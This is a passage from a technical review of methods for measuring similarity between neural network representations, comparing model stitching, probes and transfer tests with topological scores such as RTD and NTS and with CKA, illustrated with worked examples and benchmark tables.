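Balogh and Jelasity, in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, used two sanity checks for similarity methods. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in its network, and in a second network that differs only in its random seed, it should be most similar to the layer in the same position. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each method identified the right layer.

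| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching (accuracy through B) | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The failures within a single network are the most surprising, because task loss matching started from the direct-matching solution, which passes that check every time. Training then moved the map away from that solution.

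To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. For most of the stitches that task loss matching produced, the detectors could separate the mapped activations from B's own almost perfectly, which supports the hacking explanation. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the mapped activations looked normal. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failure of task loss matching as evidence that two layers are dissimilar, because such a permissive method should have connected them if any method could. That is reasonable if the map was trained well, which can be hard to verify.

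At the last hidden layer, algebra alone guarantees that task loss matching can succeed without any similarity. All that remains of B above this layer is a linear classifier, which computes $Vz+b$. Let $Wz+d$ be the best linear classifier for A's activations. Provided that the rows of V are linearly independent, choosing

$$M=V^\top(VV^\top)^{-1}W$$

gives $VM=W$, and a suitable shift corrects the constants. The stitched network then gives exactly the same answers as A's best linear classifier. At this layer, the test measures only how well a linear classifier can read the labels from A. B affects the penalty only through its own error rate, which the formula subtracts.

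### Stitching noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found similar results well below the last layer. They trained one network to recognise ten plain colours and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the map between them to assign each colour to one of the digit classes. The digit network classified 99.0% of digits correctly, and the stitched network classified 100% of the colour patches correctly at every layer they tried, even though the patches contain no shapes.

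They also tried stitching with no lower network. They picked a random centre for each class, scattered points around it, and used these points in place of activations in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest stitching positions, 96.6% at the next, and 100% at the last three. The same ResNet classifies 76.1% of real photographs correctly. In another test, they stitched a network trained on photographs into one trained to recognise birdsong. When stitched at the last layer, the combined network classified photographs from ten categories with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on birdsong.

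Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked largely because the activations were well clustered. If A's activations form one tight cluster per class, a linear map can often send each cluster to a place where B gives the required label. When the researchers added more noise around the cluster centres, the clusters became less distinct and accuracy dropped.

This complicates using task loss matching to validate a topological score. H0 bars reflect how well separated a network's clusters are. Two networks with tight class clusters will probably score as similar under RTD or NTS, and a stitch between them will probably succeed, but it would also have succeeded with clustered noise in place of A. The score could then predict the penalty without detecting anything that A and B have in common. Ruling this out would require checking that the score predicts the penalty better than a measure of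 A's clustering alone.

These experiments arguably misuse stitching, since B never trained on colour patches or photographs, but Smith and colleagues also report a test closer to ordinary practice. They made images of digits on coloured backgrounds in which either the colour or the shape was enough to identify the class. They then stitched a network that had learned to use only colour into one that had learned to use only shape. At every layer, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. This shows that the shape network can do the task with the colour network's layers, but not that the two networks rely on the same evidence. They would behave very differently on a digit with the wrong background colour.

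Even with direct matching, stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different features. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. Such networks do little better than chance on unaltered images. Yet the network stitched well into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at deep layers, with both direct matching and task loss matching. They fitted the stitching map on images that had both the added pixels and the normal content, so the map could translate one into the other.

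To fix this, they check whether the two networks are insensitive to the same changes in an image. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's layer responds to it almost exactly as it does to the real image. They fit the map on these substitutes, with B's responses to the substitutes as the target, and then test the stitched network on real images. If B responds to the substitutes very differently from the originals, the map learns the wrong correspondence and the stitch fails. Agreement with B fell to chance for the pixel-trained network, but fell less for a network that differed from B only in its random seed.

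Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard of functional similarity exists, so they judge their test by whether its results match intuitions about which networks should be alike. They tried it only on image classifiers. The test catches a failure that both ordinary methods miss, so it is a useful second test for pairs of networks that might rely on different cues.

### Transfer

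Researchers can measure transfer performance with a linear probe or by fine-tuning, which continues training the network itself on the new task.

The first claim is that a network similar to a good source network will transfer well. The second is that similar networks transfer alike, so a high similarity score goes with a small difference in accuracy. Suppose a source network reaches 90% accuracy at telling bird species apart, and two other networks reach 94% and 86%. Both differ from the source by four points, so a score that rates them as equally similar to it could fit the second claim, but it wouldn't help us choose the better one. Testing the second claim also requires networks that transfer badly, because networks that all transfer well have hardly any differences in accuracy to predict.

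Two networks can reach the same transfer accuracy by using different information. One might recognise birds by their plumage and the other by their outline, and both could reach 80%.

Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning all the upper layers can hide the difference between a trained lower half of a network and a random one. Linear probes avoid this problem, but they favour late layers, where the classes are easier to separate linearly. An early layer of an excellent network can score below a late layer of a mediocre one, so probe comparisons should use layers at the same depth.

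The difficulty of the new task matters too. Almudévar and Ortega stitched networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories. With rare exceptions, the same pairs of layers looked more similar when the task was to name the category rather than the class. Transfer presumably works the same way, so two networks might be equally good at recognising birds but not at identifying the species. A similarity score meant to predict transfer should also use images from the new task, because two networks can arrange their training images alike but arrange photographs of birds quite differently.

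### Shared probes

Shared probe accuracy is the fraction of new inputs for which $p(s(b_i))$ gives the right label, where p is the probe trained on A and s maps B's activations to A's. In the four-input example, a cut-off at 5.5 separates the a's from the b's in network one. The least-squares map from network two sends a1, a2, b1 and b2 to 4.4, 6.4, 4.6 and 6.6, so the same cut-off gets only two of the four right.

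The map must be fitted without the labels that the probe predicts. Otherwise, the algebra for the last hidden layer applies again, and an affine map can turn A's linear probe into any linear probe on B. Shared probe accuracy would then equal the accuracy of a new probe trained on B, and would not show whether the original probe transfers. Direct matching avoids this problem because it needs only activations.

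It is much easier for two networks to have equally accurate probes than to share one. Two probes that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20%, and they can rely on different cues. Balogh and Jelasity nevertheless follow an earlier benchmark in using differences in probe accuracy to measure functional difference. They take the representation with the most accurate probe as a reference and test whether a similarity score ranks the others in the same order as their probes' loss of accuracy. The representations are either copies of one layer with directions removed or layers of networks trained from different seeds.

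Across three image datasets, the Spearman correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 for direct matching and between 0.63 and 0.99 for CKA. These correlations are high, but the test is quite lenient. Probe accuracy generally rises with depth, so any score that tracks depth will do well when the comparison covers all layers. A network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape would also count as functionally the same if their probes were equally accurate.

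Shared probes can mislead in the same way as direct matching. If every road in the images used to fit the map has a car on it, the map may translate B's response to roads into A's response to cars. A car-detecting probe will then seem to work on B, but it will also detect cars on empty roads. Low shared accuracy is ambiguous too, because B may lack the information or may represent it in a form that the map can't convert. Training a new probe directly on B would show whether the information is there.

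### Choosing a standard

An affine map can undo many of the linear changes that alter RTD and NTS, and this alone could make these scores correlate poorly with affine stitching. Fitting a second map that allows only rotation and uniform scaling, which don't change the scores, would test this. The two results may not differ much, since Csiszárik and colleagues found that rotations did as well as general linear maps at later layers. The affine result matters more in practice because users can fit an affine map.

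Direct matching in both directions, measured as accuracy through the receiving network, is the fairest main standard. It also takes less compute than task loss matching, because least squares has an exact solution and the map needs no further training. A large comparison can still take a lot of compute. Balogh and Jelasity computed about 40,000 stitching maps across both methods, and their experiments used more than a year and a half of GPU time, including the training of networks, detectors and probes.

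| Test | Holds fixed | Blind to | Fairest version for a topological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss matching | Both half-networks, the task and its labels | Whether the mapped activations resemble B's own, and which cues A uses | Use only to confirm incompatibility, when careful fitting still leaves a high penalty |
| Stitching, direct matching | Both half-networks, with B's activations as the target | Different cues that always occur together in the inputs | Accuracy through B, in both directions, below the last hidden layer, with an untrained network as a control |
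| Transfer | The representation (with a linear probe) and the new task | Which information produces the accuracy | Difference in linear-probe accuracy at matching layers, with the score computed on the new task's inputs |
| Equal probe accuracy | The property and the type of probe | Whether the two probes agree on individual inputs | Use only as a baseline |
| Shared probe accuracy | The probe trained on A | Different cues that always occur together in the inputs | A map fitted without labels, in both directions, alongside a new probe trained on B |

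## Is there a reason to expect topology to predict function?

Topological scores may predict function because training a classifier tends to pull the classes apart. The classifier's last step is linear, so it can label every input correctly only if flat boundaries separate the classes in the layer below. Classes that lie far apart form clusters, which H0 bars record. A paired score measures whether the same inputs cluster together in both networks. Tulchinskii and colleagues give an exact version of this for RTD-lite, in which the number of bars that cover a given threshold equals the number of clusters in network one at that threshold minus the number in the union.

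If the clusters are tight, agreement about which inputs belong together could be enough for a good stitch, because an affine map can move A's clusters onto B's. Such a map always exists if none of A's class centres lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. With ten classes, this requires at least nine dimensions, which most layers have.

This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on the clusters being compact, and merge times don't measure that.

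### From clusters to boundaries

A simple condition guarantees that a flat boundary separates two classes: every pair of inputs from the same class must be closer together than every pair from different classes. To see why, suppose no flat boundary exists. Then some point is both a weighted average of the a's, with weights α, and a weighted average of the b's, with weights β. For two such averages that coincide,

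$$\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\beta_j\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_j\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2$$

If D is the largest distance within either class, the right-hand side is at most D². But every distance on the left is larger than D, so the left-hand side is more than D², which is a contradiction.

The condition depends only on the order of distances, so if it holds in one network, it also holds in any network that ranks all the pairwise distances in the same order. A perfect RSA score therefore guarantees that if network one meets the condition, so does network two. A perfect NTS-E score doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the core pairs. These are mostly near neighbours, and a class can be a long chain of near neighbours whose ends are far apart.

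Most of the pairs NTS compares also have little to do with the classes. With 1,000 inputs in ten tight classes, 990 of the 999 links in each tree lie inside a class. Two networks could separate the same ten classes perfectly but arrange the images within each class independently. Each tree's links would then be short in its own network and of ordinary length in the other. If the short and ordinary lengths don't overlap, each tree's links take up the bottom half of the ranks in its own network and the top half in the other, and NTS-E is about −0.75. A stitch between these networks could still be nearly perfect. Separately trained networks probably arrange the images within a class more similarly than this, but the class labels don't require it.

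RTD-lite has less of this problem because it adds up lengths, and the links inside a tight class are short. Its score therefore depends mostly on how the class centres are arranged, which an affine map can change.

### A coordinate that the task ignores

Affine maps can also shrink or discard a direction, which conflicts more clearly with topology. In the earlier four-input example, network one places a1, a2, b1 and b2 at 0, 1, 10 and 11. Another network, which I will call "padded", has a second neuron unrelated to the label.

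 It places the same inputs at (0, 0), (1, 20), (10, 0) and (11, 20), and its upper layers read only the first coordinate.

Stitching works perfectly in both directions. The map from the padded network to network one keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. The map in the other direction copies the single coordinate and sets the second to any constant. Direct matching also succeeds, because the upper layers don't use the only coordinate it gets wrong.

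The 0.9 quantile of the distances is 10.5 in network one and 22.38 in the padded network, so RTD-lite starts from these values:

| Pairs | Network one | Divided by 10.5 | Padded network | Divided by 22.38 | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1–a2, b1–b2 | 1 | 0.095 | 20.02 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| a1–b1, a2–b2 | 10 | 0.952 | 10 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| a2–b1 | 9 | 0.857 | 21.93 | 0.980 | 0.857 |
| a1–b2 | 11 | 1.048 | 22.83 | 1.020 | 1.020 |

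The minimum spanning trees have these total lengths:

- Network one: 0.095 + 0.095 + 0.857 = 1.048
- Padded network: 0.447 + 0.447 + 0.895 = 1.789
- Union: 0.095 + 0.095 + 0.447 = 0.637

(The totals use unrounded distances.) The averaged score is therefore

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1.048-0.637)+(1.789-0.637)\bigr]=0.78$$

The reordered network, which places the four inputs at 0, 10, 1 and 11, scores 0.76 against network one. So RTD-lite rates the pair with a perfect stitch as slightly less similar than the pair for which any affine map into network one gets at most three of the four inputs right.

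The score mostly reflects the size of the irrelevant coordinate. Replacing the 20s with 5s lowers the score to 0.38, and replacing them with 1,000s raises it to 0.92, while the stitch stays perfect.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. A "stripped" network keeps only the second coordinate and places the inputs at 0, 20, 0 and 20. Because a1 and b1 now share a position, as do a2 and b2, the label is lost entirely. Yet by every score in the table, the stripped network is closer to the padded network than network one is.

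| Networks compared | RTD-lite (lower is more similar) | NTS-M | CKA | Best accuracy with an affine stitch, worse direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One and reordered | 0.76 | −0.67 | 0.04 | 75% |
| One and padded | 0.78 | −0.67 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Padded and stripped | 0.50 | 1 | 0.97 | 50% |

CKA makes the same mistake, so the fault isn't specific to topology. It too depends mainly on the directions with the most variance.

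Standardising every neuron, as Wang and Hu did before applying NTS to language models, hardly helps here. RTD-lite between network one and the padded network falls from 0.78 to 0.69, and NTS-M stays at −0.67. Standardising stops a neuron from dominating because of its scale, but it gives an irrelevant neuron as much weight as a relevant one.

We can't tell from four points how often this happens in trained networks, but the low-dimensional stitches in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* suggest that it isn't limited to such small examples.

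### A line wound into a spiral

Bending causes a different kind of error, because it can leave the clusters unchanged while making a task impossible for any affine map. Suppose one network places 100 inputs along a straight line, with 50 a's one unit apart, then a gap of two units, then 50 b's one unit apart. A second network has two neurons and winds the same chain into a flat spiral, with the a's on the inside. It keeps the distances between neighbours and leaves three units between successive turns.

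Both networks have 98 H0 bars of length 1 and one of length 2 (plus the bar that never ends), and the same links produce them. NTS-E and NTS-M are both 1. On the line, a single cut-off separates the classes. In the spiral, the b's make almost a full turn around the a's, so the best straight boundary gets only about 60% of the inputs right. Stitching the spiral into network one with an affine map therefore fails.

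RTD-lite gives a difference of roughly 2.7, but only because of its normalisation. The spiral is much more compact than the line, so its 0.9 quantile is smaller, and dividing by it makes the links between neighbours look longer. Without that division, RTD-lite would be exactly zero.

A nonlinear stitch could unwind the spiral by working out each input's position along the curve from its angle and distance from the centre. But it could also undo the reordering in the other network, since a nonlinear function can send 0, 10, 1 and 11 to 0, 1, 10 and 11 respectively. Almudévar and Ortega prove that a richer family of maps can raise but never lower the representational similarity of two networks. With no limit on the map, a stitch tests only whether A's layer still contains the information B needs, however that information is encoded. A powerful enough map could even do the classification itself.

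Nonlinear stitching wouldn't bring the test closer to what topological scores measure, either. In ordinary topology, a shape stays the same under any reversible continuous deformation, but the barcode of a finite sample can change completely. In two or more dimensions, such a deformation can move any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. Nonlinear stitches would remove the failure in the spiral example but would add many more cases in which the stitch works even though the scores differ.

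### When similar representations guarantee similar function

Almudévar and Ortega prove a theorem about networks with the same information, and it has a counterpart for a restricted family of maps, such as rotations or all affine maps. Two representations are similar under a family if one map in it turns the first exactly into the second and another turns the second back into the first. Such representations are also functionally similar under the same family, for every task whose answer the input determines.

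The proof is short. If ψ turns A's activations into B's, then using ψ as the stitch gives B's upper layers exactly the activations they normally receive:

$$h_B(\psi(z_A))=h_B(z_B)\quad\text{for every input}$$

Here $h_B$ stands for B's upper layers, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the activations of A and B. The stitched network makes the same predictions as B, so the penalty is zero, and the inverse map gives the same result in the other direction. The proof assumes that each network always gives the same activations for the same input and that applying two maps from the family in a row gives another map in the family. Rotations and affine maps satisfy the second assumption.

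Real networks never match exactly, so Almudévar and Ortega also measured how the relationship holds when representations match only approximately. They defined representational similarity as the share of one representation's variance that the best map recovers from the other, and functional similarity as the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiving network's own. They computed each measure in both directions and kept the lower value. Across their 12,459 layer comparisons, the probability that functional similarity exceeded 0.95 approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. This held for rotations, rotations with uniform scaling, and affine maps. But functional similarity was often high when representational similarity was low, so high representational similarity is sufficient for high functional similarity but not necessary.

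Both halves of this finding call for some caution. The published layer counts imply that the comparisons include each network paired with itself. If so, 353 of them compare a layer with an identical copy, which guarantees some of the agreement at the top of the scale. At the bottom of the scale, some of the high functional similarity may be spurious, because the stitches came from task loss matching, which can succeed between unlike layers. All the networks were supervised image classifiers, and none were transformers.

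The four-input networks show why the condition isn't necessary. An affine map from the padded network recovers all of network one's variance, but an affine map from network one recovers only 21% of the padded network's variance. Their representational similarity is therefore 0.21, even though the stitch is perfect.

They also show that the guarantee holds only for an exact match. If the padded and stripped networks have 200s instead of 20s, an affine map recovers 99.8% of the padded network's variance from the stripped one, but the stitch still gets only half the labels right because the label is in the missing 0.2%. The experiments suggest that this failure is rare when the task is the one the networks trained on, presumably because training gives the classes a large share of the variance. I expect it to be more common for a probe that reads some minor property.

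A low RTD or a high NTS doesn't meet the theorem's assumption, because neither supplies a map. If RTD-lite is zero in both directions, every pair of inputs has the same merge time in both clouds, but the distance between two inputs can be much larger than their merge time, as it is for the two ends of a chain. NTS-M constrains the clouds even less, and Wang and Hu give two layouts that score 1 although their CKA is about 0.68. Barannikov and colleagues show that the clouds' barcodes match when RTD is zero in every dimension, but even then one cloud need not be an affine image of the other.

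A hypothesis from Almudévar and Ortega provides some indirect support. They suggest that a score unchanged by a certain family of transformations should track representational similarity under that family. In fully connected networks, representational similarity under rotations with uniform scaling accounted for 94% of the variance in CKA and 91% of the variance in RSA. RTD and NTS are unchanged by the same transformations, so they might do equally well, but this property doesn't guarantee it, since a score that gave every pair of networks a 1 would have it too. NTS also uses only a small selection of the pairwise distances, whereas CKA and RSA use all of them. Almudévar and Ortega didn't include a topological score in their comparison.

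### Conditions for a useful prediction

Topological scores could still predict stitching in trained networks, if those networks rarely resemble the padded network or the spiral. Several predictions follow from the argument so far:

1. If rescaled and discarded directions are the main source of error, RTD and NTS should predict the penalty better for stitches limited to rotation, shifting and uniform scaling than for affine ones.

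2. Removing the directions that the upper layers ignore should improve the prediction. One way to do this is to multiply each network's activations by its next layer's weights before computing distances. For network one and the padded network, this would lower RTD-lite from 0.78 to 0. The cost is that it compares the networks slightly higher up than the layer in question.

3. Errors should be lopsided. Pairs with high topological similarity should mostly have low penalties, while pairs with low similarity should have penalties of every size. A single correlation coefficient would hide this pattern, so a study should report the penalties separately for high and low scores.

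4. The exceptions among high-scoring pairs should be more common for tasks that depend on small differences. On CIFAR-100, for example, pairs with the same score should vary more in their penalties for the 100 classes than for the 20 broader categories.

5. Prediction should work best at middle layers, where two networks may have separated different classes. In late layers with tight clusters, an affine map can put the class centres almost anywhere, so the penalty should stay low even when the score changes.

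## Do topological scores track differences in predictions and accuracy?

Most of the direct evidence on topological scores concerns whether two networks give the same answers. RTD correlates with disagreement at about 0.97 when researchers compare stages of one network's training, but the correlation is close to zero for finished networks that differ only in their random seed. Both results are probably right, because the stages of a training run differ from each other much more than the finished networks do.

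### Following one network through training

Barannikov and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on CIFAR images for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). After each epoch, they recorded the output of the convolutional layers for a sample of test images and used RTD to compare it with that of the finished network. They also measured how often the two versions chose different labels. Inaccurate networks disagree more often because some of their errors are random, so the researchers divided disagreement by the average error rate. For example, two networks that each get 10% of the images wrong and disagree on 9% have a scaled disagreement of 0.9.

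RTD correlated with this disagreement at 0.976 for VGG-11 and 0.971 for ResNet-20, compared with 0.818 and 0.924 for 1 − CKA. Barannikov and colleagues call the result striking and leave its explanation to further research.

Training time is an obvious confounder. Early in training, a network differs from its finished version in almost every respect, and most of these differences shrink as training goes on. The number of epochs left would therefore also correlate strongly with disagreement, although it contains no information about shape. Checking whether disagreement and RTD fall unusually fast in the same epochs would be a more demanding test, as would comparing many networks at the same stage of training.

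The difference in units might explain why RTD did better than CKA. Training time can't explain it, since both scores followed the same training runs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred similarity tables. For small angles, 1 − CKA grows with the square of the angle, so halving the angle cuts it to about a quarter. If disagreement falls in proportion to the angle, this curvature lowers an ordinary correlation even though both quantities put the epochs in the same order. RTD adds up lengths, so it doesn't have this curvature.

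The ensemble experiment suggests that a score's units affect how closely it appears to track disagreement. Barannikov and colleagues trained four ResNet-20 networks from different random starting points and compared them with four produced by Fast Geometric Ensembling, which collects its networks from a single training run and is known to give less varied ones. The average scaled disagreement between pairs was 34% lower in the second group (0.607 instead of 0.915), RTD was 32% lower (10.45 instead of 15.27), and 1 − CKA was 65% lower (0.033 instead of 0.094). They conclude that RTD measures diversity on the same scale as disagreement. But converting the CKA averages to angles gives 25.0 and 14.8 degrees, a drop of 41%, so most of CKA's mismatch with disagreement comes from its units. Two group averages are also too few to test a correlation, because any score that rates the second group as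 more alike would pass.

### Changing one thing at a time

Barannikov and colleagues also kept ResNet-20 fixed and altered the test images in eight ways, including noise, blur and rotation, gradually increasing the strength of each alteration. They compared the network's activations and predictions on the original images with those on the altered images. The correlation with prediction disagreement ranged from 0.936 to 0.990 for RTD and from 0.851 to 0.928 for 1 − CKA.

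In a transfer learning experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100 to classify CIFAR-10 images and tracked how it changed. Because the experiment followed a single network, it doesn't test whether similar networks transfer equally well. They also added increasing noise to the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates images. RTD between its internal activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, compared with 0.79 for CKA.

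Each of these experiments varies only one thing, such as the strength of the blur, and everything measured rises with it. The correlations therefore mostly show whether two curves bend in the same way, and the better score depends on which curve it has to match. When Barannikov and colleagues replaced disagreement with the error rate, 1 − CKA had the higher correlation in nine of ten comparisons. Some examples:

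| Change | RTD and disagreement | 1 − CKA and disagreement | RTD and error rate | 1 − CKA and error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.982 | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| Greyscale | 0.990 | 0.928 | 0.856 | 0.958 |
| Brightness | 0.975 | 0.854 | 0.921 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.966 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 images | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 images | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

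So RTD's advantage is specific to disagreement, and someone who cared about accuracy would choose CKA on the same evidence.

One experiment did compare many different networks. Barannikov and colleagues computed RTD between the word embeddings of 90 recurrent language models with different architectures, then drew a map that puts models with a low RTD close together. They coloured each model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. They expected models with similar embeddings to have similar perplexity, but they give only the map and no correlation.

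### A benchmark of finished networks

*Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first proposed judging similarity scores by differences in the accuracy of probes. Balogh and Jelasity adapted this benchmark to evaluate direct matching. The original benchmark tested three scores, none of them topological: CKA, a score based on canonical correlations, and orthogonal Procrustes, which measures the distance that remains after the best rotation of one representation onto the other.

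In *ReSi*, Klabunde and colleagues extended the idea to 24 scores, including RTD and IMD, across 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they generally trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. The BERT language models also started from different pretrained versions. All the compared networks had finished training, so the stage of training can't confound the result.

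For each pair, they computed every similarity score at the last hidden layer, using ten samples of 500 inputs for RTD. They then calculated its Spearman correlation with three differences in behaviour:

- the difference in accuracy
- disagreement about the labels
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class probabilities, which also picks up changes in confidence that leave the label the same

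The main results cover one network type per domain: GraphSAGE on Flickr (a graph of linked photographs), BERT on SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled by sentiment), and ResNet18 on ImageNet100 (photographs in 100 classes). A positive correlation means networks with less similar representations behave more differently. Jaccard similarity, included for comparison, measures how much an input's ten nearest neighbours overlap between the two networks, averaged over inputs.

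| Score | Accuracy: graph | Accuracy: language | Accuracy: vision | Divergence: graph | Divergence: language | Divergence: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.14 | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| IMD | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports similar correlations for the same scores on seven vision networks trained on ImageNet100. Its BERT and ResNet18 accuracy figures match those of Klabunde and colleagues to two decimal places for all 24 scores, so Khandait and Gerken probably copied the older results. Their tables are therefore a convenient source but not an independent replication.

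The next table gives the median and range of the correlations across 23 settings: ten with graphs, six with text and the seven with ImageNet100. It leaves out CIFAR-100 and the language results that average over all the words of an input.

| Score | Difference in accuracy | Disagreement | Divergence of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | 0.05 (−0.44 to 0.32) | 0.03 (−0.29 to 0.48) | 0.04 (−0.34 to 0.54) |
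| IMD | −0.08 (−0.26 to 0.37) | 0.02 (−0.16 to 0.33) | 0.05 (−0.39 to 0.41) |
| CKA | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.66) | 0.08 (−0.24 to 0.58) | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.58) |
| Jaccard | −0.04 (−0.32 to 0.32) | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47) | 0.32 (−0.30 to 0.54) |

RTD's correlation with the difference in accuracy is positive in 12 settings and negative in 11, about what we would expect by chance. However, CKA and Jaccard do no better, which suggests that the problem is with the test. Networks that differ only in their seed usually have almost the same accuracy, and much of the measured difference may be luck. For example, the Cora dataset has 1,000 test documents. If exactly one of two equally good networks is correct on 10% of these documents, their measured accuracies will typically differ by about one percentage point by chance, and no similarity score could predict that part of the difference.

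RTD's failure to predict outputs is more informative, because Jaccard partly succeeds on the same networks. Jaccard's correlation with the divergence is positive in 21 of the 23 settings, compared with 14 for RTD. RTD does best on Cora, where its correlations are 0.54 for one type of graph network and 0.49 for another, while CKA's are 0.43 and −0.03. On ImageNet100, RTD's correlations range from −0.27 to 0.20.

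The benchmark may underestimate RTD for two reasons. First, it computes RTD on samples of 500 images, which include only about five of the 50 test images in each ImageNet100 class, while Jaccard uses neighbours from all 5,000. RTD-lite could handle all 5,000 but came out after the benchmark. Second, the benchmark uses the last hidden layer, but topological scores may work best at middle layers, as the argument about tight clusters suggests. Two networks' predictions also depend on their final classifiers, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their prediction tests whether the last hidden layer or the classifier caused a difference.

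### How a correlation of 0.97 can disappear

A score's correlation with behaviour depends on how much the behaviour varies in the sample. Suppose a score equals the true difference between two networks plus an unrelated error. If the true differences have standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation e, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

The correlation r is 0.98 when s is five times e, but 0.29 when s is 0.3 times e, even though the score is equally precise in both cases. Comparing the first epoch with the last gives a large s, while comparing ten well-trained networks with the same architecture and data gives a small one.

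This probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results, but not why Jaccard does better than RTD among the same networks. For those networks, RTD's errors must be larger relative to the differences in output. Some of these errors could come from sampling, and some from differences in shape that don't affect the output, like the irrelevant coordinate in the padded network.

A large increase in RTD during training is good evidence that the network's predictions are changing too. But if one pair of trained networks has an RTD of 15 and another pair has an RTD of 16, we can't conclude that the second pair's predictions differ more.

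### Forty-five pairs from ten networks

Klabunde and colleagues mark correlations significant at the 5% level with one star and those significant at the 1% level with two. If the 45 pairs were independent, the thresholds would be correlations of about 0.29 and 0.38, but they aren't independent because each network appears in nine pairs.

A single unusual network can produce a high correlation. Suppose one of the ten trained badly and differs from the rest more than any other network does, in both accuracy and representation. Its nine pairs then rank highest on both measures. Even if the other 36 pairs are in random order, the Spearman correlation averages 0.48, which is easily enough for two stars (p < 0.01). This could easily be a coincidence. If one network is unusual in its accuracy and one in its representation, for unrelated reasons, they will be the same network one time in ten, so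 a result labelled as a one-in-a-hundred event would occur in one case out of ten.

A permutation test can allow for this by shuffling whole networks. The test keeps the table of similarity scores fixed, reassigns the ten accuracies to the networks at random, and recalculates the correlation. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

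The stars are also hard to compare because the number of comparisons behind them seems to vary. On ResNet18, a score based on linear regression gets a star for a correlation of 0.21 with the divergence, while another score gets none for 0.28. Linear regression gives a different value depending on which network predicts the other, so each pair probably counts twice, giving 90 comparisons without adding any networks. For BERT on SST-2, even a correlation of 0.15 with disagreement has a star, which would fit about 190 pairs, the number that twenty networks give. RTD's correlation of 0.33 with the divergence has two stars for BERT on SST-2 but only one for SmolLM2, a larger language model, on a different dataset.

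The stars give little support to RTD in any case. Only three of its 23 correlations with the difference in accuracy have a star, and two of those are negative.

### Larger differences in training

The other four tests in the benchmark don't use predictions to judge the scores. In three of them, Klabunde and colleagues trained each group of networks in a different way and checked whether networks from the same group score as more similar than networks from different groups. Each group has five networks with different seeds.

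- **Random labels:** some groups learned from correct labels, and others from labels that were partly or wholly random.
- **Shortcuts:** the training data contained an extra clue to the right answer, such as a coloured dot on each image, which was more reliable for some groups than for others.
- **Augmentation:** the groups trained on data with different amounts of distortion, such as noise added to images.

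The fourth test, layer order, checks whether a score rates layers of one network as less similar the further apart they are.

The first three rows of the table give the area under the precision–recall curve, which equals 1 if every same-group pair scores as more similar than every mixed pair. With three groups, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so random ranking would give about 0.3. BERT's augmentation test has only two groups, so random ranking would give about 0.45. The last row gives a Spearman correlation. Each cell lists the graph, language and vision results in that order, for the same three network types as before.

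| Test | RTD | IMD | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.59, 0.27, 1.00 | 0.37, 0.47, 1.00 | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.35, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00, 0.39, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.34, 0.67 | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.64, 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 1.00, 0.38, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.30, 0.56 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.39, 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.98, 0.39, 0.97 | 0.82, 0.54, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.55 |

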